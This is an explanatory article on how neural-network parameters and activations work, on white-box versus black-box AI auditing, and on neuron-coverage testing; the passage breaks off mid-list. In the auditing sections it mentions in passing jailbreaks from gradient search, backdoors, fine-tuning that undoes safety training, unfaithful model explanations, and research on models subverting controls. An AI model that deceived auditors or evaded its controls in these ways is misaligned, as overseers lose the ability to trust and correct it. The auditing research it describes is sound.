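# Weights, biases and activations in deep neural networks: what white-box analysis can and cannot show

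## How weights, biases and inputs produce a neuron's activation

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier takes in the brightness values of a picture and returns a score for each kind of object the picture might show. A language model takes in a numerical encoding of some text and returns a score for every possible next word or word fragment. The network computes these scores in stages. Each stage multiplies the numbers it receives by stored constants called weights, adds up the products along with other stored constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The results, called activations, go on to the next stage.

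In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed an artificial neuron as a simplified model of a nerve cell, a unit that fires when enough of its inputs fire. The neurons in present-day networks have little in common with biological ones. They output graded numbers instead of all-or-nothing pulses, and a mid-sized language model has more than a million of them.

Weights, biases and activations matter for safety because nothing else in the network determines what it does. Anyone with a copy of the model can read every weight and bias, and can record every activation while the model runs. Testers, engineers who try to prove properties of a network, and researchers who try to explain its behaviour from the inside all start from these numbers. The numbers are hard to understand, however. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which presents a tool for translating the activations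 of the company's Claude models into text, describes activations as long lists of numbers that nobody can easily decode.

### One neuron and one layer

A neuron takes in several numbers, v₁ to vₙ, and puts out one. It has a weight for each input, a learned number that multiplies that input. A positive weight makes the neuron's sum rise with the input, a negative weight makes it fall, and a weight of zero disconnects the two. The neuron also has one bias, a learned number that joins the sum whatever the inputs are. (The word has nothing to do with social or statistical bias.) The sum is the neuron's pre-activation:

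u = b + w₁·v₁ + w₂·v₂ + … + wₙ·vₙ = b + Σ wᵢ·vᵢ

An activation function then converts the pre-activation into the number that the neuron passes on, its activation. The simplest one in wide use is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

v = max(0, u)

The bias therefore sets the point at which a ReLU neuron switches on. With one input, a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.3, the activation stays at zero until the input passes 0.3, then rises with the input. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) bases its definition of a network on these two steps. It lists sigmoid and tanh, both smooth S-shaped curves, among the alternatives to ReLU.

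Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer. If the matrix W holds their weights, one row per neuron, and the vector b holds their biases, the whole layer takes two lines:

u = W·v + b

v′ = max(0, u), entry by entry

The vector v′ is then the input to the next layer. The layers between the network's input and output are called hidden layers, and a network with several of them is called deep. Neurons in the output layer usually have no activation function, so their pre-activations are the network's output. The weights and biases together are called the network's parameters.

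A network's parameters exist before any input arrives, and once training ends they stay the same for every input. An activation is computed when the network processes a particular input, and the next input replaces it. Huang and colleagues mark this difference by writing 𝒩 for a network and 𝒩[x] for the same network on an input x. Each u and v has a definite value only in 𝒩[x].

One worked example uses a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, with every bias at zero. On the input (0, 1), the first hidden layer has pre-activations 1, −2 and 1, so its activations are 1, 0 and 1. The next layer's pre-activations are 3, −2 and 8. A weight's influence depends on the activation it multiplies. Three fairly large weights, −7, 6 and 4, lead out of the second neuron, but they have no effect on this input because that neuron's activation is zero.

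### A network small enough to compute by hand

Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1, and a network has to judge whether their readings x₁ and x₂ agree. The right answer is "agree" exactly when the readings differ by less than 0.5. The network has three hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₃ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = 0.5 + 2·h₁ − h₂ − h₃

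A value of y above 0 counts as "agree", and any other value counts as "disagree". The hidden layer has six weights, in a matrix W with rows (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and three biases, −1, 0 and 0. The output neuron has the weights 2, −1 and −1 and the bias 0.5, so the network has thirteen parameters in total.

Take the readings (1, 0). The first pre-activation is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so h₁ = 0. The second is 1 − 0 = 1, so h₂ = 1. The third is 0 − 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into h₃ = 0. The output is 0.5 + 2·0 − 1 − 0 = −0.5, which means "disagree", and readings that differ by 1 do disagree. Two further inputs go the same way:

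| Readings (x₁, x₂) | Pre-activations | Activations h₁, h₂, h₃ | y | Network's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0, 1, −1 | 0, 1, 0 | −0.5 | disagree | disagree |
| (0, 1) | 0, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | −0.5 | disagree | disagree |
| (1, 1) | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 2.5 | agree | agree |

The thirteen parameters are the same in every row, while the activations change from row to row.

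The network would not work without ReLU. If the hidden neurons passed on their pre-activations unchanged, the terms x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ would cancel, leaving y = 2·x₁ + 2·x₂ − 1.5. On (1, 0) that gives 0.5, a false "agree". Other weights would not help, because layers without an activation function always reduce to a single linear formula. At the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), a linear formula gives the average of its values at (1, 0) and (0, 1). If it correctly gives negative numbers for those two inputs, it must also wrongly give a negative number for two identical readings of 0.5.

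Changing one parameter can change several answers. If the bias of h₁ rises from −1 to −0.5 and the other twelve numbers stay the same, the first pre-activation on (1, 0) becomes 0.5, so h₁ = 0.5 and y = 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5. The answer changes to "agree", which is wrong, and by symmetry the same happens on (0, 1). On (1, 1) the output rises from 2.5 to 3.5 and the answer stays right. If the bias instead falls to −1.5, the pre-activation of h₁ on (1, 0) and (0, 1) is negative, so ReLU outputs 0 and y does not change. On (1, 1) y drops to 1.5, which is still "agree". Equal changes to the bias in opposite directions therefore have different effects, which a reader could not have learned from the table without the formulas.

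### Where the numbers come from

The sensor network has round numbers to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Real networks get their parameters from training. Engineers choose the architecture (how many layers, how many neurons in each, which activation function), the training data and a loss, a formula for how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The parameters usually start as random numbers, and a training program then adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the loss.

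The tool for this is the gradient, which measures how much an output changes per small change in an input, an activation or a parameter. Suppose the sensor network is at the stage of training just described, with the bias of h₁ at −0.5, and the next training example is the input (1, 0) with a target of −0.5. The output is 0.5, so the loss, taken as the squared difference between output and target, is 1. At this point, the loss changes by 2 per unit of y, y changes by 2 per unit of h₁, and h₁ changes by 1 per unit of its bias, since the neuron is on. The gradient of the loss with respect to the bias is therefore 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. The program subtracts a small multiple of this gradient, say a tenth, from the bias, which changes from −0.5 to −0.5 − 0.4 = −0.9. Now h₁ = 0.1 and y = 0.5 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.3, so the answer is "disagree" again.

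In practice, a program computes the gradients of all the parameters in one backward pass through the layers, called backpropagation, and then updates them all together. If a ReLU neuron's pre-activation is negative on an input, its gradient is zero, so that example does not change the neuron's own weights and bias. This happens to h₃ on the input (1, 0).

Training moved the bias of h₁ to −0.9 because that lowered the loss. The calculation didn't use a concept such as "both readings are high" or any other description of what the neuron is for. People don't set the individual parameters of a trained network or assign them meanings. Researchers who later look for meanings in single neurons often fail to find them, and Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes this as a serious roadblock to understanding how language models work.

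Developers may also alter the parameters once more before release. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of language models with downloadable parameters, describes quantized versions, which store each weight with fewer bits. This reduces the largest model from 64 to 19.2 gigabytes. In the versions for mobile devices, some weights have only 2 bits, enough for four distinct values before scaling, and the activations are rounded to 8 bits. Google DeepMind trains the models to tolerate this rounding and describes the impact on quality as minimal. A quantized copy still has different parameters and produces somewhat different activations, so someone who analyses the full-precision file is not analysing exactly the network that runs on the phone.

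### The same arithmetic in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it as a running sum. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents the token, and every layer i adds two more vectors to it:

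r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

The first addition, a⁽ⁱ⁾, comes from attention, the part of the layer that moves information between tokens. The second, m⁽ⁱ⁾, comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains the neurons and processes each token separately.

In its plain form, an MLP is a larger version of the sensor network. Each hidden neuron in the sensor network has one outgoing weight, 2 or −1, because the network has a single output. A neuron in a transformer's MLP can add to every entry of the residual stream, so it has one outgoing weight per entry, and these weights form a vector. The neuron's activation multiplies this vector, and the result is added to the stream. The vector is a parameter, so it stays the same for every input, while the activation varies. If a neuron's output vector were (0.5, −1, 0), it would add (1.5, −3, 0) on a token where its activation was 3, and (0.05,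 −0.1, 0) on a token where its activation was 0.1.

Many recent models use a gated variant, in which a neuron has two sets of incoming weights. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, write it as

MLP(x) = W_out ( σ(W_gate·x) ⊙ (W_in·x) )

where x is the vector that enters the MLP, σ is the activation function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The activation of neuron i is the product of two numbers, σ(w_gate·x) and w_in·x, and its output vector is the i-th column of W_out. The formula contains no biases, and many current language models do without them in their MLPs. In the Llama 3 models σ is a function called SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Since the second factor can have either sign, a gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron adds its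 output vector in reverse.

The vector x is usually a normalised copy of the residual stream, meaning that the model has rescaled it to a standard size. Gemma 4 also normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so each neuron's contribution depends partly on the activations of all the others in its layer.

Researchers often also call the entries of the residual stream "activations." Arora and colleagues distinguish these entries from MLP neurons because the activation function applies to each neuron individually, whereas each entry of the residual stream is a sum of contributions from all earlier components.

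Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that Alibaba's Qwen team released with its configuration in August 2026, has 27 billion parameters and 64 layers. Its residual stream has 5,120 numbers per token, and the MLP in each layer has 17,408 neurons. Processing one token therefore produces 64 × 17,408 = 1,114,112 neuron activations. According to ApX's specification sheet, *Qwen 3.8 27B*, the MLPs are gated, so each neuron has three weight vectors of 5,120 numbers, or 15,360 weights. In total, the MLP neurons account for about 17.1 billion parameters, well over half of the model.

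The model has 27 billion parameters however long the text is, but the number of activations grows with every token. After roughly 24,000 tokens, the MLP neurons have produced more activations than the model has parameters. At the model's standard limit of 262,144 tokens, a single input produces about 292 billion MLP activations.

Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model, so every parameter takes part in processing every token. Most of the leading open models are instead mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer holds many alternative MLPs and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. Google DeepMind lists one Gemma 4 model at 26 billion parameters, with 3.8 billion active at a time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion, with 49 billion active. The parameters of these models are also fixed, but neurons in the MLPs not selected for a token have no activation for it, not even zero.

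### Different numbers, same function

Even complete knowledge of a network's behaviour would not determine its parameters. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter space symmetry as a transformation of the parameters that leaves the network's output unchanged for every input and every setting of the parameters. ReLU networks have two well-known kinds of symmetry.

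The first is reordering the neurons within a layer, which leaves the network's output unchanged as long as each neuron keeps its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. Swapping h₁ and h₃ in the sensor network changes the rows of W to (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1), the biases to 0, 0 and −1, and the output weights to −1, −1 and 2. For the readings (1, 1), the hidden activations change from 1, 0 and 0 to 0, 0 and 1, but the output is still 0.5 + 2·1 = 2.5. The output neuron adds up its weighted inputs, and the order of the terms does not affect the sum.

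Rescaling is the other kind. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) derives it from a property of ReLU: for any positive α, max(0, α·u) = α·max(0, u). If one multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and its bias by α, its activation grows by the factor α on every input, and dividing the outgoing weights by α cancels the change. With α = 10, the first neuron of the sensor network becomes

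h₁ = max(0, 10·x₁ + 10·x₂ − 10)

and its outgoing weight falls from 2 to 0.2. On (1, 1) its activation is 10 where it was 1, its contribution is still 0.2 × 10 = 2, and y is still 2.5. The bias has to change along with the weights. With the bias left at −1, the readings (1, 0) would give h₁ = 9 and y = 0.5 + 1.8 − 1 = 1.3, a wrong "agree".

The size of an activation alone does not show how much the neuron matters. An activation of 10 with an outgoing weight of 0.2 adds the same amount to the next neuron's input as an activation of 1 with an outgoing weight of 2. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's activation by a positive factor does not change whether it is zero.

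A layer of d neurons can be ordered in d! ways and rescaled by d independent factors, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026). The three hidden neurons of the sensor network therefore have six orderings, each with three freely adjustable scales. For one MLP layer of Qwen3.8-27B, the number of orderings has more than 66,000 digits.

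*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) points out that reordering neurons preserves the network's function in many architectures, whereas rescaling is more specific to ReLU and functions that share its scaling property. SiLU lacks this property, so the gate weights of a gated neuron that uses it can't be rescaled this way. The other factor of the neuron's activation, w_in·x, is linear, so w_in can be rescaled even by a negative constant if the output vector is rescaled to compensate. The sign of a gated neuron's activation is therefore a convention, since reversing the signs of both w_in and the output vector changes an activation of 3 to −3 but leaves the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream unchanged.

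These symmetries also complicate comparisons between networks. Two networks that start from different random numbers and train on the same data usually end up with very different parameters while computing similar functions. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) cites work suggesting that the parameters of such networks may be close once the neurons are reordered. The same paper shows that reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries of a ReLU network for a sizeable set of parameter settings (in mathematical terms, one of positive measure), but that other settings have further, "hidden" symmetries.

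The example network of Huang and colleagues contains a redundant neuron, the second in its first hidden layer. This neuron has incoming weights of 0 and −2 and a bias of 0, and the inputs range from 0 to 1. Its pre-activation, −2·x₂, is never above zero, so its activation is zero on every permitted input. Its outgoing weights, −7, 6 and 4, could therefore be any other three numbers without changing the network's outputs.

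## What white-box access lets an analyst see

A tester who sees only the outputs of Huang and colleagues' example network can't tell that its redundant neuron exists. A tester who also records activations will find that the neuron's activation is zero on every input tried, which suggests that it never activates. Someone who reads the neuron's incoming weights and bias can prove this without running the network.

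### From source code to parameters

Software engineers distinguish two ways of testing a program. In black-box testing, the tester runs the program and checks what comes out. In white-box testing, the tester also reads the source code and chooses inputs accordingly. An ordinary program for the sensor task might consist of two instructions:

if x₁ > x₂, set d = x₁ − x₂; otherwise set d = x₂ − x₁

if d < 0.5, answer "agree"; otherwise answer "disagree"

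Each instruction has two branches, so a run can take four paths. The readings (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.4) together exercise all the branches, and (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.2) cover the remaining two paths. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes coverage of statements, branches and paths as a long-standing indicator of whether a program has been tested enough. Reading the code also exposes faults that tests would miss. If someone had added a line that outputs "agree" whenever x₁ is exactly 0.3718, random inputs would almost never trigger it, but a reader would notice it at once.

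An analyst learns much less from reading the program that runs a neural network. The program multiplies, adds and applies max(0, u) in the same order whatever the input, so a single input runs every line. The sensor network with the bias of h₁ at −1 and the faulty version with that bias at −0.5 run the same code. Both correctly answer "agree" on the readings (1, 1), but the faulty version is wrong on (1, 0) and (0, 1). Running every line therefore tests almost nothing except that the program doesn't crash. The parameters determine the network's behaviour, and a rule like the one about 0.3718 could be spread over thousands of weights. Researchers who adapt coverage to networks count neurons or patterns of activation instead of lines.

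### What each kind of information adds

A tester who sees only the answers "agree" and "disagree" can check whether the network is correct on chosen inputs. Access to the score y, or to a language model's probabilities for the next token, also lets the tester see how close an answer is to changing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such probabilities give more accurate estimates of what a model tends to do than repeated sampling of its answers.

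Activations can distinguish inputs that produce the same output. The readings (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same y, but only h₂ is on for the first and only h₃ for the second, so the activations show which sensor read higher. An analyst who can also overwrite activations during a run can test what they do. Setting h₁ to zero on (1, 1) lowers y from 2.5 to 0.5, which still means "agree", so h₁ isn't necessary for getting that input right. However, activations have to be recorded during the run. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which concerns investigations after something has gone wrong, lists them among the evidence that exists only briefly and that operators rarely store.

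A gradient shows which way to move each input to change the output. At the readings (0.8, 0.1), y is −0.2, and its gradient is −1 for x₁ and +1 for x₂. Lowering x₁ and raising x₂ moves y towards "agree", and at (0.69, 0.21) y has reached 0.02. A single backward pass computes the gradient for every input. A tester without access to gradients could estimate them by changing one input at a time slightly, which takes two extra queries here and 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

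Anyone who has the weights, biases and architecture can calculate all of the above for any input and reason about inputs that nobody has run. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. An auditor can fine-tune a model in the same way to find out whether a dangerous ability is absent or only suppressed.

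Even the complete set of final weights does not show how training produced them. Developers save copies of the parameters during training, called checkpoints, and analysts can compare these to see when a behaviour appeared. In the sensor network, two checkpoints would show the bias of h₁ moving from −0.5 to −0.9 and the false "agree" on (1, 0) disappearing in the same step. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Training data can help explain why a behaviour appeared. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found hateful and child-abuse material in widely used datasets after earlier checks had missed it.

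### Four definitions of white-box

Researchers agree that black-box access means inputs and outputs only. They disagree about nearly everything else, and activations are the main point of difference.

| Source | Reading activations | What white-box access includes | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | grey-box | weights and gradients as well as activations | outside the scheme |
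| Casper and colleagues | grey-box if other access is limited | weights, activations, gradients, fine-tuning | separate "outside-the-box" access |
| Charnock and colleagues | grey-box | viewing and changing activations, gradients and output scores | separate scale for information |
| Dehghantanha and Homayoun | white-box | weights, checkpoints, training data, training pipeline | part of white-box |

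The share of coverage criteria that count as white-box depends on the definition. Guo and colleagues class 73.4% of the criteria in their survey as grey-box, 13.9% as white-box and 12.7% as black-box. Most of the grey-box criteria read activations, so they would count as white-box under a looser definition that includes any look inside the network.

The meaning of "grey-box" varies even more. For Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the typical grey-box investigator works at a company that has deployed someone else's model, and has logs, prompts and records of the model's actions but no model internals. A grey-box tester in the survey by Guo and colleagues has activations and may have no logs. The two might share only access to the model's inputs and outputs. Even two papers with an author in common, Casper, draw the boundary between grey-box and white-box differently. Casper and colleagues (2024)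 list fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues (2026) count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box and only fine-tuning with a custom loss function as white-box.

Here, white-box access means full access to a model's internals, including its parameters and its activations and gradients for any input. Grey-box access means access to some of these but not all, for instance activations without weights, and black-box access means access to none of them. These terms don't cover access to training data, source code or company documents.

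### Are outputs enough for an audit?

When Casper and colleagues argued for white-box access in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models could, as far as the public knew, do little more than send queries. Their central argument is that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but, without further assumptions, can't show that no failure exists. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and typical test sets have missed jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers on them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve this, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached their answers.

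The evidence that internal access produces stronger attacks is strongest for image models, where gradient-based methods dominate. Gradients are harder to use on text, because text consists of separate tokens and can't be changed by small amounts. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box methods are competitive for text. But several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from gradient searches on an open model and also worked on the closed ones. These searches produce strings of apparent nonsense that a human tester would be very unlikely to try.

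Casper and colleagues' example about political flattery is less convincing. They argue that if a classifier can't tell from a model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, this is stronger evidence than any set of sample conversations that the model isn't telling each group what it wants to hear. The inference works only if the classifier would have found the information had it been there, though they do describe such methods as imperfect.

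*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries show how the system would behave in practice, work for any architecture, and carry less risk than deeper access. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient, which is compatible with treating it as a minimum. An auditor with the weights can still run every black-box test, so the dispute is over when the additional information justifies the additional risk.

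### Can an auditor copy the model?

The main risk is that someone leaks or reconstructs the model. Withholding the weights doesn't prevent this, as the sensor network shows. Suppose an auditor can choose the readings and see the activation of h₁, but not its parameters. The readings (1, 1), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) give activations of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The neuron is on each time, so

w₁ + w₂ + b = 1

w₁ + 0.5·w₂ + b = 0.5

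0.5·w₁ + w₂ + b = 0.5

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives w₂ = 1, subtracting the third from the first gives w₁ = 1, and b must then be −1. Three activations are therefore enough to recover all three parameters. Gradients can give a weight more directly. The gradient of y with respect to h₁ is 2, which is the outgoing weight.

Reconstructing the weights of a large model takes far more measurements, but running the model also produces far more of them. A neuron in Qwen3.8-27B has 10,240 incoming weights, and one input of maximum length produces 262,144 activations of that neuron. An auditor who could record all of these activations, along with the vectors entering the neuron, would in principle have more than enough equations to solve for the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore consider a ban on sharing weights neither necessary nor sufficient. Sharing a small subset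 of weights would probably do little harm, whereas sharing the products of weights and activations might allow reconstruction. Charnock and colleagues add that outsiders have inferred details of a model's architecture, such as the width of its layers, even from output probabilities.

Developers can let auditors run white-box analyses without handing over the numbers themselves. The auditor sends a program to the developer's servers through a restricted interface and gets back only the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. In a variant they describe, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. The interface still has to limit what it returns, or it will leak the parameters as h₁ did. Casper and colleagues consider how to balance flexibility and security an open research problem.

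The other main reply is to bring the auditors to the model. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely handle secrets under contract. Working on-site gives auditors more freedom than working through an interface and makes copying harder. Auditors will still remember what they saw, but Casper and colleagues note that AI companies already hire researchers from one another, so employees may be the bigger risk. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts and logs of everything an evaluator does, though they acknowledge that these safeguards take staff time.

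### What outside evaluators could inspect in late 2026

At the start of 2026, auditing practice was still close to what Casper and colleagues had criticised. Charnock and colleagues reported that outside evaluators often had only black-box access, sometimes for less than a week. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance and placed the best existing audits at the lowest. They called for auditors' access to non-public information, including model internals, to increase with the level of assurance sought.

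In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw chains of thought. A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer. It can be very informative, but it is an output, and Charnock and colleagues count access to it as black-box.

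Anthropic went further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. This access may not include recording activations or opening weight files, since a company need not let every employee do so. The first results, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), instead concerned how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of it.

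OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors and provided for a secure, on-site environment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task: model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, and conversations with staff. A checkpoint is a set of weights, but an assessor who is only allowed to run it learns no more about its internals than any other user. METR, for example, is assigned to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its access includes "sampling" checkpoints, which means generating outputs from them.

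Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's smaller pilot, described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, gives it six weeks of access to a few models, with raw chains of thought, records of earlier test runs and safety documents. Transluce says this is not comparable to the "employee-level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will disclose which requests for further access OpenAI refused.

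In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two assessors seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to people not yet approved and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. Her objections concern what the company knows and does, which even complete access to the weights would not reveal.

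Only Goodfire's assignment explicitly covers the inside of the network. According to the statement quoted by Mowshowitz, its interpretability researchers will "analyze model internals" to monitor and debug training runs. Such work normally requires activations, but the statement does not specify which internals Goodfire will see or whether it can read the weights directly. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

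## Coverage criteria: measuring which internal states a test suite reaches

A test suite is the set of inputs used to test a program or network. Software engineers judge a test suite partly by its code coverage, the share of the program's statements or branches that at least one test executes. No test can expose a fault in a line that never runs, so low coverage is a warning sign. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a European standard for space software that requires 100% statement coverage at two levels of criticality.

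In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) confirmed that code coverage reveals little about neural networks. On each of the fifteen networks they tested, ten randomly chosen inputs executed all the code. They proposed counting the neurons that a test suite activates instead of the statements it executes. Other researchers have since proposed dozens of alternatives, which differ in what counts as a separate internal state.

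### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues count a neuron as activated by an input if its activation exceeds a chosen threshold t. The neuron coverage of a test suite T is the share of neurons that at least one input activates:

NCov(T) = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for some x in T) / (number of neurons)

The sensor network has three hidden neurons. With a threshold of zero, the readings (1, 0.8) activate h₁ and h₂, so coverage is two thirds. Adding the readings (0, 1), which activate h₃, raises coverage to 100%.

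The argument for the measure is that different neurons respond to different features of the input, so a suite that activates more neurons exercises more of what the network has learned. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 activated neurons on average, compared with 45.9 for two images of different digits. The ten inputs that ran all the code activated at most 33.1% of any network's neurons, and at most 1.5% in classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

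The comparison with statements works best for ReLU neurons and a threshold of zero. An inactive neuron then outputs zero and has no effect on the next layer, just as a skipped statement has no effect. Pei and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75 in their comparison with code coverage. At that threshold, a neuron with an activation of 0.7 counts as untested even though it passes that value to the next layer. A positive threshold also makes coverage depend on each neuron's arbitrary scale. For example, h₁ has an activation of 0.1 on the readings (0.6, 0.5). In the rescaled network, where h₁ is ten times larger and its outgoing weight ten times smaller, the activation is 1 and exceeds the threshold, although both networks compute the same function.

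Where layers produce values in different ranges, Pei and colleagues first scale the activations within each layer:

scaled activation = (activation − layer minimum) / (layer maximum − layer minimum)

The minimum and maximum are taken over the layer's activations on the current input. On (0.5, 0.45), scaling changes the sensor network's hidden activations from 0, 0.05 and 0 to 0, 1 and 0. The largest activation in a layer becomes 1, however small it was, unless all the activations are equal, in which case the formula divides by zero. Scaling makes layers comparable but doesn't remove differences in scale between neurons in the same layer.

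### How DeepXplore searches for inputs

A tester who wants higher coverage has to find inputs that activate new neurons, and also has to know the right answers for them. The DeepXplore tool avoids labelling by hand. It compares several networks trained for the same task and treats a disagreement as a sign that at least one is wrong. The search goes as follows:

1. Take an unlabelled input x, the seed, that all the networks assign to the same class c.
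2. Pick one network j at random and form the objective Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁·Fⱼ(x)[c], where Fₖ(x)[c] is network k's score for class c. It rises when network j moves away from c and the others stay with it.
3. Pick a neuron n that no test has activated yet and add λ₂·fₙ(x), where fₙ(x) is its activation.
4. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the input, restrict it to realistic changes, and move x a small step along it. This is gradient ascent, the reverse of the steps that reduce the loss in training.
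5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, each time with a newly picked neuron in place of the last one, until network j disagrees with the rest. Save x as a test, record which neurons it activated, and continue with another seed until coverage reaches the target.

The restrictions depend on the task. For photographs, the tool may only change the brightness of the whole image or darken rectangular patches to imitate dirt on a lens. For Android apps, it may only add entries to the file that lists an app's permissions and components, so that the app keeps working.

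Two versions of the sensor network can illustrate one step of the search. Network A has the usual bias of −1 on h₁, and network B has a faulty bias of −0.5. On the seed (0.5, 0.05), both output "agree", with y at 0.05 in A and 0.15 in B. If the search selects A as the network to change, uses y as the score and sets λ₁ to 2, the objective near the seed is y_B − 2·y_A = −1.5 + 3·x₁ + x₂, with gradient (3, 1). A step of 0.05 times the gradient leads to (0.65, 0.1), where y is −0.05 in A and 0.45 in B. A now outputs "disagree", while B still outputs "agree". The readings differ by 0.55, so A is right and B is wrong, even though the search selected A as the network to change.

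The coverage term contributes nothing in this example. Neuron h₁ of network A is off at the seed, and a ReLU neuron that is off has zero gradient, so the gradient gives no direction for switching it on. The term can help when the activation function is smooth, or when a neuron is already weakly on but below a positive threshold.

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks with 132,057 neurons in total. Starting from 2,000 seeds per network, they found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each. The tool took about a second to find each disagreement on a laptop. One steering network correctly turned left on a road scene but turned right, into the guard rail, when the image was slightly darker. On average, the generated inputs covered 34.4% more neurons than the same number of ordinary test inputs and 33.2% more than adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network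 get them wrong.

Neuron coverage contributed less to these results than the tool's design suggests. In three runs on digit classifiers, turning on the coverage term raised coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements, from 871 to 776 in the first run. Pei and colleagues considered this worthwhile because the inputs became more diverse. However, they measured diversity as the average pixel distance between each generated image and its seed, which doesn't show how much the generated images differ from one another.

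Comparing networks cannot reveal an error that they all share, and it works poorly on nearly identical networks. When the training data of two digit classifiers differed by one image out of 60,000, the search found no disagreement between them in 1,000 steps.

### Ranges and rankings

Neuron coverage gives each neuron only two states. Ma and colleagues define finer ones by running the training data through the network and recording each neuron's lowest and highest output, lowₙ and highₙ. They call the interval between these values the neuron's major function region and everything outside it the corner-case region. Three criteria follow:

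- k-multisection neuron coverage divides each neuron's interval into k equal sections. It is the number of sections that the test suite reaches, over all neurons, divided by k times the number of neurons.
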